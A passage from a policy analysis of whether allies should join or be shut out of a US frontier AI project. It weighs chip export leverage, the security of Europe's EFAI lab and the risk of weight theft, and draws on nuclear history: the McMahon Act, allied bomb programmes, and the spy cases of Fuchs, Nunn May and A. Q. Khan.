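An allied programme would depend on American chips, which gives Washington a way to stop it. The Blueprint's notes say that computing power "in practice" means US-produced GPUs and that its plans assume continued access to them. For example, Finland's LUMI-AI, a public European supercomputer due in 2027, is built around processors from AMD, an American company (Lilly 2026, *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*).

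Washington could require export licences for such chips and then refuse or delay them. Machines already in Finland would keep running, but if the cost of a leading training run more than doubles every year, a programme that can't buy new chips soon falls behind. The threat alone might deter a government from investing billions in a data centre it may never be able to fill.

Washington might not use this power against a programme that stays behind. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* interprets the US decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip as part of a "moving gap" policy, which aims to keep China permanently behind while American companies go on selling to it. If the same logic applied to allies, EFAI could buy all the chips it wanted until it came close to catching up.

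Allies have their own leverage because ASML's machines print the circuits on advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean companies supply equipment, materials and memory. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, proposes that allies first use these chokepoints together to bargain for access to American models, and build their own only if that fails. The same coalition could later run the larger project.

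The best-known test of allies' leverage is not encouraging for them. *Challenges to Chokepoints* examines the talks between Washington and The Hague from 2022 to 2024 over selling an older type of ASML machine to China. The Netherlands eventually restricted exports, and Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* puts the cost at billions of dollars in lost sales. The article still sees the machines as proof that America doesn't control the most important lever, but in this case the Dutch used it as Washington wanted. They did so assuming that the United States was a reliable partner, an assumption the article says American trade policy is now testing.

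Timing also favours Washington. If ASML stopped deliveries, chip factories due to open in a year or more would suffer first, whereas an American chip embargo could disrupt the next allied training run. The Netherlands would also need Japan and South Korea to join in, and Leicht thinks neither would risk its ties with the United States.

The chip veto is the best answer supporters of exclusion have to the concern that parallel allied programmes would increase net leakage, because a programme without chips has little to leak. The veto is less effective against theft, since an ally with a few thousand chips could still run stolen American weights.

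### How well an allied programme would guard its secrets

Security plans for the European laboratory are less advanced than its research plans. Before the launch, CFG warned that work on reliable models would be "a lucrative target for espionage and theft" and listed security among five decisions that the founders had to get right. Libnanews lists the next steps as choosing a director, setting up the two legal entities and reserving computing time, none of which concerns security. The Blueprint sets no target level for protecting model weights. The outside estimates given earlier put American companies at roughly SL3, which would already be hard for a new laboratory to reach.

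EFAI's design could make it harder to protect. Its researchers would use public computing infrastructure in several countries, and public supercomputers generally serve many outside scientists. The gigafactories would also sell to public and private customers across Europe. A laboratory that rents time on a shared machine can't close the building to everyone else, as a company with its own data centre can, so its security depends on the operator's staff and on how well the operator separates users.

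Training across borders would create more copies of the model. The Blueprint suggests linking data centres in different countries, and cites as a precedent a French-British project on federated learning, in which each centre keeps its own data and contributes to a shared model. This protects each country's data from the other, but each site generally has to hold at least part of the model during training. The Blueprint would limit the number of these sites by having fewer core facilities than member states.

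US officials also worry about allied companies' links to China. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Reed mentioned a Wired report that the June cutoff was partly a response to Anthropic giving the South Korean company SK Telecom access to Mythos. US officials alleged that SK Telecom had ties to China. Officials who distrust a company as a customer would hardly trust it to help build a frontier model, though the alleged ties don't show that anything leaked.

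None of this gives a value for r. EFAI has no frontier model to protect yet, so it could reasonably spend less on security now than a leading American company does. The risk is that, if one of its projects succeeded, it would have to improve its security quickly just as theft became more valuable. A well-funded programme on Leicht's scale could build secure sites from the start, although the hurry to catch up would make this harder.

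### Output that is public by design

Security matters less if a programme intends to publish its work. The European Commission says that EUROPA's model will be "openly available" and should perform at the forefront of global AI. If it succeeds, anyone will be able to download and run the weights. Europe could not recall the copies, and users could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. For that model, r is effectively 100%. In the earlier worked example, raising r from 50% to 100% for the strong programme would increase total leakage under exclusion from 23.5% to 37%, if the model were as dangerous as the example assumes.

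EFAI's founders say they want to practise open science, and they also hope researchers will start companies based on the results. These goals can conflict, since a start-up may want to keep its best method secret. According to Libnanews, the launch announcement doesn't specify how the laboratory will license its results, models or model weights. EFAI could therefore publish everything, publish papers but keep the weights private, or decide case by case.

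Published methods could matter more than published weights, because China has the chips and engineers to use a better training method but has little use for a model worse than its own. EFAI's purpose is to find new methods. If it published a breakthrough, Chinese and American companies could apply it at a scale that Europe couldn't match, and Europe might then spread a dangerous capability without building a dangerous model itself. But American and Chinese researchers also publish important methods, so a European discovery adds to proliferation only if others would not soon have made it.

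A larger multinational programme would face the same choice. Abecassis and colleagues let the founding members decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these options, and assume licensing for illustration. They also see it as an advantage that governments with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold a model from everyone else. That difficulty is attractive to a country that fears exclusion, but it might also prevent members from agreeing to lock away a dangerous model in time.

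### What a lagging programme would add

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The Blueprint, written in late 2025, gives a lag of three months for some capabilities and more than six months overall. If four months is about right, stealing weights from an allied programme a year behind the frontier would give a thief little beyond what anyone can already download for free. This also weakens the earlier worry that a criminal group could benefit from an ally's two-year-old model, since the group can already get a better open model.

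The lag may grow. The Blueprint expects security agencies to press developers not to publish open models once these become dangerous enough. A closed AGI project would also leave followers that rely on distillation with nothing to copy. Leicht thinks the American lead might realistically be 12 months. The table shows, by inference, how the length of the lag changes the value of stolen allied weights.

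| Allied programme's lag | If open models stay about four months behind | If open releases stop |
|---|---|---|
| Under four months | Valuable to most thieves, including China | Valuable to most thieves, including China |
| Four to 12 months | Little value, except for unusual capabilities | Valuable to criminals and small states, perhaps to China |
| Over 12 months | Almost no value | Some value to criminals and small states |

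An average also hides differences between tasks. An open model might be four months behind on general tests but much further behind on finding software flaws, so an allied laboratory that specialised in cyber defence could have something worth stealing even if its general models were mediocre. The table covers only weights, not training methods. An allied programme that had hired from American laboratories but lacked chips might produce a poor model while using training methods well worth stealing.

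## What US allies did when shut out of the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the closest historical test of how allies react when the US keeps a decisive technology to itself. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, barred Americans from giving nuclear weapons information to any other country. Britain and France then built their own bombs. West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan took steps towards one and stopped, while most other allies never tried. The law shut all of them out, so exclusion alone cannot explain why some built bombs and others did not.

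### Britain, from partner to outsider and back

British work on a bomb began before the main American project. In July 1941 the Maud Committee, a group of scientists advising the government, reported that Britain could build a uranium bomb in time to affect the war. The Americans soon overtook the British, and in January 1943 they sharply reduced the information they shared. British officials looked into building their own plants, but these would have taken too many workers and too much steel from the war effort, so Churchill bargained for Britain's readmission to the American project.

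Churchill regained British access to the bomb project through the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information about it to a third country without the other's consent. Churchill also let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project, including its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

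In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep cooperating after the war, but Congress knew almost nothing about their agreements when it passed the McMahon Act. Americans who broke the law could face life imprisonment or death, according to *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018), a study of American alliances and nuclear proliferation. Fear of espionage also counted against Britain, because one of its physicists, Alan Nunn May, had just gone to prison for passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

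In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Britain tested it in October 1952, six years after the McMahon Act cut off its access to US nuclear weapons research. British scientists could still use what they had learned before the cutoff. William Penney, who led the design, had worked at Los Alamos, and his device used plutonium and the same implosion principle as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. If Washington admits an ally to a secret project and then expels it, the ally has both a grievance and the skills to start its own project, which may be worse for proliferation than never admitting it.

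Close cooperation between the US and Britain resumed in 1958. Lanoszka explains that Eisenhower was more willing to share, that both governments wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis, and that the Soviet Sputnik launch had alarmed NATO. Britain was also less of a proliferation risk because it already had the bomb. Congress amended the law to let the government share weapon designs, but only with allies that had made substantial progress on their own, and at first only Britain qualified. The rule rewarded allies for having built a bomb. An AGI project that admitted only countries with strong AI laboratories would create the same incentive to build independently.

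Renewed sharing also gave the United States some control over the British arsenal. Britain received 60 American Thor missiles, but the United States kept custody of their warheads. After its own missile projects failed, Britain came to depend on American Polaris missiles and later Trident. George Ball, a senior American diplomat, wanted President Johnson to use Britain's economic weakness to make it give up nuclear weapons. Johnson refused because he needed British help with other Cold War commitments.

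### Whether Britain would have built the bomb anyway

Most of the evidence suggests that Britain would have built a bomb even with full American cooperation. The Maud Committee had recommended one before the partnership began. Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, quoted by Lanoszka, attributed the 1947 decision to a feeling that Britain had to deter an enemy with atomic weapons, that a great power needed every major new weapon, and that science had to make up for small numbers. None of these reasons depends on the McMahon Act. The programme's chief scientist called the bomb the test of "a first class power".

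But exclusion probably strengthened the motive. Lanoszka thinks Britain would have preferred to develop the weapon with the United States, and that fear of abandonment added to its interest. By one official's later account, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued for a British bomb in October 1946 because he did not want an American secretary of state to talk to any successor of his the way one had just talked to him. Bevin was objecting to dependence on an ally, much like the complaint Leicht describes in AI.

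The American and British governments came closest to testing the alternative to exclusion in 1949, when they discussed concentrating production in the United States and giving Britain some American-made bombs. The talks collapsed after Klaus Fuchs was arrested in early 1950, so nobody knows whether Britain would have given up a separate programme in return.

Inclusion might not have prevented a British bomb either. The historian Wellerstein notes that Washington essentially accepted that British participation in the Manhattan Project would lead to one. The McMahon Act most likely made the British programme more independent and more determined, with its own weapons laboratory and plutonium plants. The chance that Britain would start a programme (s in the earlier calculation) was already high, and exclusion accounts for only a small part of it.

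### France and the reactor at Dimona

France was excluded even during the war. Several French physicists escaped to Britain in 1940 with most of the world's supply of heavy water, a liquid that some reactors use. They later worked at a British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, but American officials distrusted them, partly because their former leader, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a Communist. The Quebec Agreement barred Britain from sharing secrets with the French government without American consent. The scientists still took their experience home, and Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had worked on extracting plutonium in North America, went on to lead that work in France.

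According to Lanoszka, the French government did not set up groups to work on a weapon until the end of 1954, about a decade after the wartime exclusion. The lack of American secrets may have delayed France's bomb, but it was not the immediate reason France built one. Lanoszka attributes the decision mainly to security concerns. American doctrine had come to rely on nuclear weapons, yet Eisenhower did not use them to help France in Indochina. During the Suez crisis in 1956, the United States turned against both France and Britain. French military leaders also concluded that only countries with their own arsenals would have real influence over common defence plans. In 1959 de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether future presidents would risk American cities to keep Paris free.

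France tested its first bomb in February 1960. A guest in the ChinaTalk interview *Will Everyone Get Nukes* calls France the only formal ally that built the bomb because it doubted the American guarantee. The British case fits this, since Britain decided to build its bomb two years before NATO existed, when it had no formal guarantee to doubt. The United States also had few ways to stop France. The French economy grew about twice as fast as Britain's between 1950 and 1973, and by 1965 France was putting pressure on the dollar by converting its reserves into gold.

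By then France had passed the technology on to Israel. According to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), Israel's nuclear programme in 1958 consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. Over the next seven years France built a large reactor at Dimona and a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from its fuel. It also supplied a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. The United States strongly opposed an Israeli bomb, but by the time its intelligence agencies understood the scale of the programme, it had few options left.

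The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (September 1961) projected that without continued French aid on the same scale, the Israeli programme would slip by at least a year or two. France had already been helping for several years by then, so the delay would probably have been much longer if it had never helped at all.

France's help in building Israel's Dimona reactor is the clearest case of an ally outside the American programme passing nuclear technology to another country. Britain's record offers limited evidence on whether France would have done the same as a partner. Australia tried and failed to buy tactical nuclear weapons from Britain between 1956 and 1963, when Britain highly valued its cooperation with the United States. The British may have had other reasons to refuse, and two cases cannot establish a rule, but a partner that depends on American designs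 has more to lose from passing them on.

Israel was not hostile to the United States, so the transfer did not add to net leakage as defined here. Other allied exports came closer to doing so. Kroenig lists 12 countries that received sensitive nuclear help up to 2000, and American allies supplied seven of them. France helped Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan and Egypt, West Germany helped Brazil, and Italy helped Iraq, which later fought the United States. West Germany and Italy had no bombs of their own, but they passed on some of the technology they had gained from their civilian nuclear industries. Keeping an ally from finishing a weapon therefore did not stop it from becoming a supplier.

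### Allies that started and stopped

West Germany's interest in the bomb grew after July 1956, when rumours spread that Eisenhower planned to cut the US Army by a third. The following year it joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons, which de Gaulle cancelled in 1958. Washington then offered substitutes for a West German bomb. It stationed hundreds of thousands of troops in the country, and *Article Review 50* (Miller, 2016) points out that it even gave West German forces physical access to American nuclear weapons under a NATO plan. It also proposed a Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear fleet in which several allies would take part. When Johnson abandoned that proposal, Bonn again showed interest in a bomb.

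American intelligence analysts judged in April 1966 that West Germany could have a first nuclear device in two years with material it made itself, or in one year with material the United States and Britain had already supplied for peaceful purposes (National Security Archive, *West German Capabilities and Intentions to Produce and Deploy Nuclear Weapons*). It would have to break its agreements either way, and the analysts thought it almost certainly would not decide to start a programme for several years. The summary in the Wilson Center's *National Intelligence Estimate 23-66* (1966) adds that Bonn would probably want to keep its options open.

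Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. West Germany signed it in November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt took office, according to the National Security Archive. The US ambassador at the time considered West Germany in effect the world's third-largest nuclear country because of the American weapons on its soil. West Germany shared in the use of these weapons but didn't have the secrets of making them.

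South Korea began a nuclear weapons programme after the American guarantee weakened. The Nixon Doctrine of 1969 gave allies the main role in their own defence, and Nixon then withdrew an American division from South Korea. Lind and Press (2025) say that fears about American credibility led President Park Chung-hee to start the programme. In response, Washington threatened the country's civilian nuclear industry, including finance for a new power reactor, and between 1974 and 1976 it got Seoul to ratify the NPT and give up a French reprocessing plant. South Korea also depended on American trade, technology and troops, so it could not easily refuse.

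Pressure did not remove the original fear, however. In 1977 President Carter planned to withdraw American ground forces, and South Korean interest in a bomb worried Washington again. Carter dropped the plan, but South Korea still broke nuclear safeguards in the early 1980s, according to Lanoszka.

Taiwan was harder to stop, though it was weaker. It began its programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test, and bought a Canadian research reactor that could make at least 10 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. In the early 1970s American and West German officials blocked its purchase of a reprocessing plant. The Ford administration formally demanded that Taiwan stop. The Carter administration made Taiwan agree to give up its plutonium, then found a secret uranium enrichment programme and shut that down in 1978. Taiwan went on to experiment with plutonium in the 1980s.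 The effort ended only after the deputy director of its nuclear institute, who had been working for American intelligence, defected with the details. Washington then forced the reactor to close by threatening to cut off its heavy water.

Reassurance could do little for Taiwan, because Washington was improving relations with China, which Taiwan feared, and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979. The United States stopped Taiwan's nuclear work through a combination of spying, inspections and control over supplies. Lanoszka thinks the spying mattered more than the threat of sanctions, because Taiwan resumed secret work after each warning and stopped when the Americans found it.

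### Guarantees, threats and their limits

Many allies want a bomb mainly to deter an attack, so a US security guarantee can replace a share in the technology. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and found that guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek nuclear weapons. In their introduction to the same journal issue, Gartzke and Kroenig describe the study as using better data on guarantees and separate measures for exploring, pursuing and acquiring weapons. Kroenig's study also found a lower risk of proliferation among countries allied to a nuclear power, but the result was statistically weak and disappeared in one of three models.

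The main difficulty is that many countries wanted the bomb despite having a security guarantee. Miller cites a count that 12 of 27 American clients (44%) explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Lanoszka finds that five of 14 NATO allies at least considered them, compared with one of seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Ladha's *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017) accepts that guarantees usually help, but points out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan moved towards nuclear weapons while under a guarantee.

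These counts don't refute Bleek and Lorber, because countries that receive guarantees tend to face serious threats and might have sought weapons even more often without that protection. The counts do show that a guarantee on paper is not enough to keep an ally from seeking weapons. Lanoszka argues from his case studies that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the American troops stationed near them, and that large, unilateral withdrawals prompt their interest in nuclear weapons. He thinks keeping an ally from becoming interested is much easier than stopping it once it has begun.

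Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, puts more weight on threats. He studied West Germany between 1954 and 1969 in detail and concludes that a protector may have to threaten to abandon an ally that keeps seeking the bomb. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on the protection, and it must come with a promise that protection will continue if the ally complies. For West Germany, losing American troops would have been worse than giving up a bomb that was still years away.

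Miller admires the study but asks how many troops or how much consultation a protector has to offer. He also asks why allies would begin programmes if they could foresee the threat, and suggests that Washington had no reputation for punishing proliferators before the 1970s. Lanoszka objects more fundamentally that if fear of abandonment drives an ally towards the bomb, threatening to abandon it could make matters worse. He thinks domestic politics and prestige did more to end West German interest. A new chancellor took office just before the signature, which fits his view. Jonas Schneider also challenged Gerzhoy's account in a published exchange, *The United States and West Germany's Quest for Nuclear Weapons* (Schneider and Gerzhoy, 2016).

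Korda (2018) offers a way to reconcile the two views, arguing that guarantees alone and threats alone both encourage allies to hedge by keeping the means to build a bomb without openly building one. South Korea fits this well. It publicly stopped its weapons work when Washington threatened its reactors, but it still had doubts about American troops and continued some of the suspicious work.

### When sharing technology spreads weapons

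The evidence on giving allies technology is less favourable to inclusion than the evidence on protecting them. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied agreements to help other countries with peaceful nuclear energy. He found that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor made a country more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". Civilian help makes a bomb easier to build because it gives a country skills and materials that it can also use for weapons. West Germany, for example, could have halved its time to a first device by using imported fuel, though it never did.

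The desire for a bomb could also lead to civilian agreements, because a government that already wants one has good reason to ask for civilian help. Suppliers may also choose risky recipients. After examining more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, Fuhrmann himself found that suppliers use nuclear aid to strengthen allies and the enemies of their enemies. Such countries often face threats that would make them want weapons anyway. Only nine countries acquired the bomb by 2000, so the great majority of agreements did not lead to one. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains four specialists' responses to the study.

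Kroenig looked only at the most dangerous kinds of help, which he defined as weapon designs, large amounts of weapon-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. His model covered 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and estimated how such help changed a country's risk of acquiring a bomb in a given year, controlling for wealth, industry, rivals, alliances, political system and trade. Such help raised the risk by 711%, or about eightfold. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, it raised the risk by 338%. When he compared recipients with the most similar countries that got no help, the increase was more than 1,200%.

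These figures are less exact than they look. Only nine countries in the study acquired nuclear weapons, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. The model's margin of error runs from roughly 2 to 28 times the risk. Removing any one of the three countries did not change the main finding, but the comparison cannot account for everything that made suppliers choose them. In Israel, for example, France chose to help a determined government with capable scientists, which might well have found another route.

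Wellerstein criticises Kroenig's definition of help because it leaves out British participation in the Manhattan Project. Counting Britain would strengthen Kroenig's conclusion, since it would add another recipient of help that built a bomb. It would also make the finding more relevant to a joint AGI project, where members learn by working together without needing to receive a finished plant.

In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig found that a supplier's strategic position best predicts whether it will share nuclear technology. Very powerful states are less likely to share it, because the spread of nuclear weapons limits their ability to use force abroad. States are more likely to help if they share an enemy with the recipient and are less exposed to pressure from a superpower. France fit this description when it helped Israel. An excluded ally that built its own AI might therefore be more willing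 than Washington to share it, probably with other countries that feared the same rival. The ally would have less reason to share it with the rival itself.

Together, the studies give some support to withholding technical secrets from allies while offering them protection. Security guarantees seem to reduce the desire for a weapon, and technical help seems to increase the ability to make one. But the studies do not settle the case for or against a joint project, since none of them measured what happens when allies receive secrets under common security rules and give up their own programmes.

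### The conditions under which exclusion led to a bomb

The cases differ mainly in whether the ally trusted its protector, whether it could afford to build and whether Washington could punish it.

| Ally | Source of doubt | Substitute on offer | American leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Stood alone in 1940, cut off in 1946 | No formal guarantee until 1949 | Considerable, but little used | Bomb in 1952 |
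| France | Indochina and Suez | NATO guarantee | Weak by the 1960s | Bomb in 1960, then help for Israel |
| West Germany | Rumoured troop cuts | Troops and shared use of weapons | Strong | Stopped, but kept civilian fuel technology |
| South Korea | Loss of an American division | Remaining troops | Very strong | Stopped, with later violations |
| Taiwan | American opening to China | A weakening treaty | Very strong | Stopped after repeated intervention |
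| Australia | British and American withdrawal from Asia | A pledge without troops | Little used | Stopped for domestic reasons |

Allies built the bomb when they were able to and doubted that the United States would protect them. They usually stopped when Washington offered a believable substitute for their own bomb and could punish them for continuing. Taiwan shows that punishment and good intelligence can work even when the substitute is poor. An ally can also lose interest for its own reasons, as Australia did when a new Labor government ratified the NPT in 1973 and preferred to spend the money on health care and universities.

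Six cases are too few for a reliable rule, and historians study them partly because those countries came close to a bomb. Of the 14 non-American NATO members in Lanoszka's count, two built one. Norway, which bordered the Soviet Union, showed almost no interest in building a bomb. But it agreed to help supply Israel's reactor at Dimona, so even an ally satisfied with its own protection could spread the technology.

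The bargain is also less secure than it was. Dalton (2026) reports that some officials and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw again see merit in allies having nuclear weapons. Payne (2026) describes renewed interest in Germany but doubts it will lead the country to leave the NPT under present conditions. Allies that question a nuclear guarantee backed by decades of treaties and troop deployments will probably want more than a verbal promise about AI.

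### How AI differs from the bomb

It isn't clear what an AI guarantee would promise. A nuclear guarantee gives an ally deterrence without a weapon of its own. An ally that fears being left behind by AGI wants access to its economic benefits, protection against its military uses and some say over both. Washington could promise all of these, but the June 2026 cutoff showed that it can withdraw access within days. Troops made the nuclear promise believable because they were costly to station abroad and allies could easily see if they left. The closest AI equivalent might be a copy of the model on servers in the ally's country, which would be much harder to take back but would also give China another copy to steal.

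AI is also commercially useful. West Germany could give up the bomb and still become rich, and Australia saved money by giving it up. A country that gives up frontier AI might lose industries, tax revenue and military power. If the threat from Russia or China ended, Germany and Japan would lose much of their reason to build a bomb, but they would still have a commercial reason to build AI. Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology, because the same model can help a company write software and an army find weaknesses in its enemy's networks. Fuhrmann's warning about civilian nuclear help may therefore apply even more strongly to AI.

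Private companies build today's leading models, so a modern McMahon Act would have to restrict knowledge that thousands of their employees already use. Many of those employees are foreigners who could take it home, as Penney did. Washington still has leverage over supplies, though the supplies are now AI chips rather than reactors and heavy water.

An AI model is also much quicker to copy than a bomb. A country that stole a bomb design still needed years to produce the plutonium or enriched uranium, in plants large enough for spies and inspectors to find. Even with French engineers on site, Israel took most of a decade to build a weapon. An ally that held the weights of a dangerous model could send them to another government in hours or days, and the recipient would need only enough chips to run it. Washington spent about 20 years finding and closing Taiwanese facilities one after another,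 but it might not learn that weights had been transferred until someone used them.

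## Leaks and spying by allies, inside and outside shared programmes

One of an ally's scientists can pass a core project's secrets to a hostile state, or the ally's government can steal them for its own use. Admitting the ally puts more of its people in a position to leak, while excluding it gives its government a reason to steal. Four spy cases show how access, motive and vetting combined. In three of them, someone working in an allied programme passed secrets to another country, and in the fourth, an ally stole from the United States.

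### Klaus Fuchs and the British Mission

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who fled the Nazis to Britain in 1933 and became a British citizen. In 1941 Britain cleared him to work on Tube Alloys, its atomic project, according to the British government's historians in *What's the Context?* (2020). The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates his offer to spy for the Soviet Union to 1942, so he was already a Soviet agent when he left for the United States in 1943.

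American officials did not vet Fuchs themselves. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted Britain's assurance that MI5, its security service, had cleared every member of the British Mission, the scientists it sent to work on the bomb. MI5 knew of allegations that Fuchs had been a communist before the war. One of its officers reasoned that he would be less of a security risk in America, where he would find it hard to meet communists. British officials also chose not to tell the Americans much about his background. An AGI project that relied on its allies' vetting would face the same problem.

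The British at Los Alamos had wide access, and some led groups there. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Otto Frisch ran the group on critical assemblies and Egon Bretscher ran the one on the "Super", the planned hydrogen bomb. Fuchs worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb and met his Soviet courier in New York and Santa Fe. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, the information he passed on, combined with information from other sources, helped the Soviet Union effectively copy the American design.

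Klaus Fuchs went on spying after the United States shut Britain out. In 1946 he took a senior post at Harwell, Britain's new atomic research centre, where MI5 investigated him and found nothing incriminating. In November 1947, more than a year after the McMahon Act, the US Atomic Energy Commission cleared him for another visit, just over two weeks after a British office in Washington requested it. He stopped spying in 1949, and Britain arrested him the next year after American codebreakers found signs of him in Soviet messages.

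Fuchs therefore leaked from a shared programme while Britain was a partner, and from Britain's parallel programme after the partnership ended. The cutoff kept most new American secrets from him, but he could still pass on the ones he remembered, as well as British secrets he learned at Harwell.

### The Americans who leaked from the same laboratory

If Washington had kept the British out of Los Alamos, the Soviet Union would have lost Fuchs, its best source there, but it probably would still have learned the secret. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at the laboratory, offered information to the Soviets in 1944. David Greenglass, an American soldier who worked there as a machinist, gave sketches of bomb parts to a spy ring run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Both had American clearances and, like Fuchs, passed on information about implosion, the method used to set off the plutonium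 bomb.

The British leak still mattered because Fuchs understood more of the physics than Greenglass did, and because having several independent reports let Soviet scientists check them against each other. His arrest also helped expose an American leak. He and Greenglass had used the same courier, Harry Gold, whose confession led the FBI to Greenglass.

The partners' share of the damage looks different per person. The British Mission sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos, and one of them, Fuchs, was a spy. That is a rate of around 4%, about eight times Dean's rough figure of 0.5% for the Manhattan Project's most important employees. But the 4% depends on one man and would have been zero if he had stayed in Britain, so we can't use it to set q, the leak chance that each partner adds.

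### Alan Nunn May in Montreal

Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the edge of the project, leaked American plans from Cambridge before he had worked in North America. He had joined a Communist Party group in 1936 and visited the Soviet Union, according to a biographical note by Cambridge University Library. Britain still recruited him for atomic research in Cambridge in 1942. That year he gave a Russian diplomat a memorandum on the state of the project and on British and American plans.

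From 1943 to 1945 Alan Nunn May worked on reactors at the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, where an officer of Soviet military intelligence approached him. The Nuclear Museum says he borrowed research documents from the library and passed on copies. He handed over tiny samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233 and described his visits to a Manhattan Project laboratory in Chicago. The Independent quotes a statement he dictated just before he died, in which he said of the Russians, "It seemed to me that they ought to be informed".

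Nunn May was the first person convicted of giving atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, according to his obituary in the NZ Herald. But History of Rights' *Alan Nunn May* argues that the Canadian spy ring was never in danger of giving away research on the bomb itself. That may be too generous to him, since the samples he handed over came from the bomb project. He still did much less damage than Fuchs, mainly because he had less access. Britain had cleared both men despite signs of communist sympathies, but Nunn May worked on reactors in Montreal while Fuchs worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. This partly supports Belfield's and Thurnherr's idea of admitting allies to parts of a project, although Nunn May's trips to Chicago show how visits can weaken compartmentalisation.

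Both men spied from North America while Britain was a partner, and they acted out of sympathy for a third country. Greater trust between governments would not have changed their motives. MacAskill argues that countries with a share in the benefits have less reason to steal, but his argument is about governments and does not cover a scientist who is loyal to another country.

### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

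Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco in 1971 to enrich uranium with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. Its founding agreement, the Treaty of Almelo, has common provisions on non-proliferation, safeguards and the protection of information (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). On paper, Urenco was close to the consortium of allies with joint security rules that supporters of a shared AGI project want.

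Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, gained access to Urenco's enrichment programme through a subcontractor. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, and within a week he was visiting the advanced enrichment plant at Almelo, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes the supposedly secure plant as relaxed, with a snack shop in the centrifuge building and workers without full clearance regularly passing through. By late 1974 Khan had an office at Almelo. He left the Netherlands around the start of 1976, taking secret centrifuge blueprints with him, according to Expatica.

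The Dutch government never fully established what Khan had taken. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* quotes the published version of the official inquiry, which could not prove that he had deliberately taken or passed on secret data but found it plausible that Pakistan got the data through him. According to a Dutch radio programme summarised by Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a secret version from 1979 concluded that Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges, probably including an advanced model called the 4M. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was later overturned.

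The designs then spread beyond Pakistan, as Khan's network sold nuclear know-how to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported that international inspectors in Libya saw two types of centrifuge equipment that diplomats said were clearly based on Urenco designs. Accounts differ over which Urenco machine was the model. Arms Control Wonk (2006) traces the network's P-1 centrifuge to a design called CNOR, while the Dutch radio programme linked the machines in Iran and Libya to the 4M. In either case, secrets from three American allies reached states hostile to the United States, so the leak counts towards net leakage in a way that France's help to Israel does not.

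Partners also depended on the Netherlands to tell them about Khan. In June 1979, more than three years after he had left, a British minister told Parliament that the consortium's joint committee had discussed the allegations the week before (Hansard 1979). In January 1980, the MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had waited four years to inform Britain. Margaret Thatcher answered that it was still unclear how much Dutch officials had understood about what Khan was doing (Hansard 1980). Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later claimed that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go.

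Supporters of a closed project can point out that common rules didn't protect Urenco from its least careful contractor. Opponents can reply that Urenco was itself a parallel programme. The United States had kept its enrichment methods secret since the McMahon Act and sold its allies enriched uranium instead, and the Europeans built their own enrichment programme, which leaked.

It is less clear how far American secrecy caused Urenco. The three countries wanted a fuel supply for their nuclear power stations that did not depend on Washington, a commercial motive much like the one behind Airbus. They also didn't need American secrets to get started, because German and Austrian prisoners had developed an important type of centrifuge in the Soviet Union after the war, and some of them brought their knowledge back in the 1950s. American secrecy probably made a European plant more attractive, but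 the Europeans might well have built one even if Washington had shared its methods.

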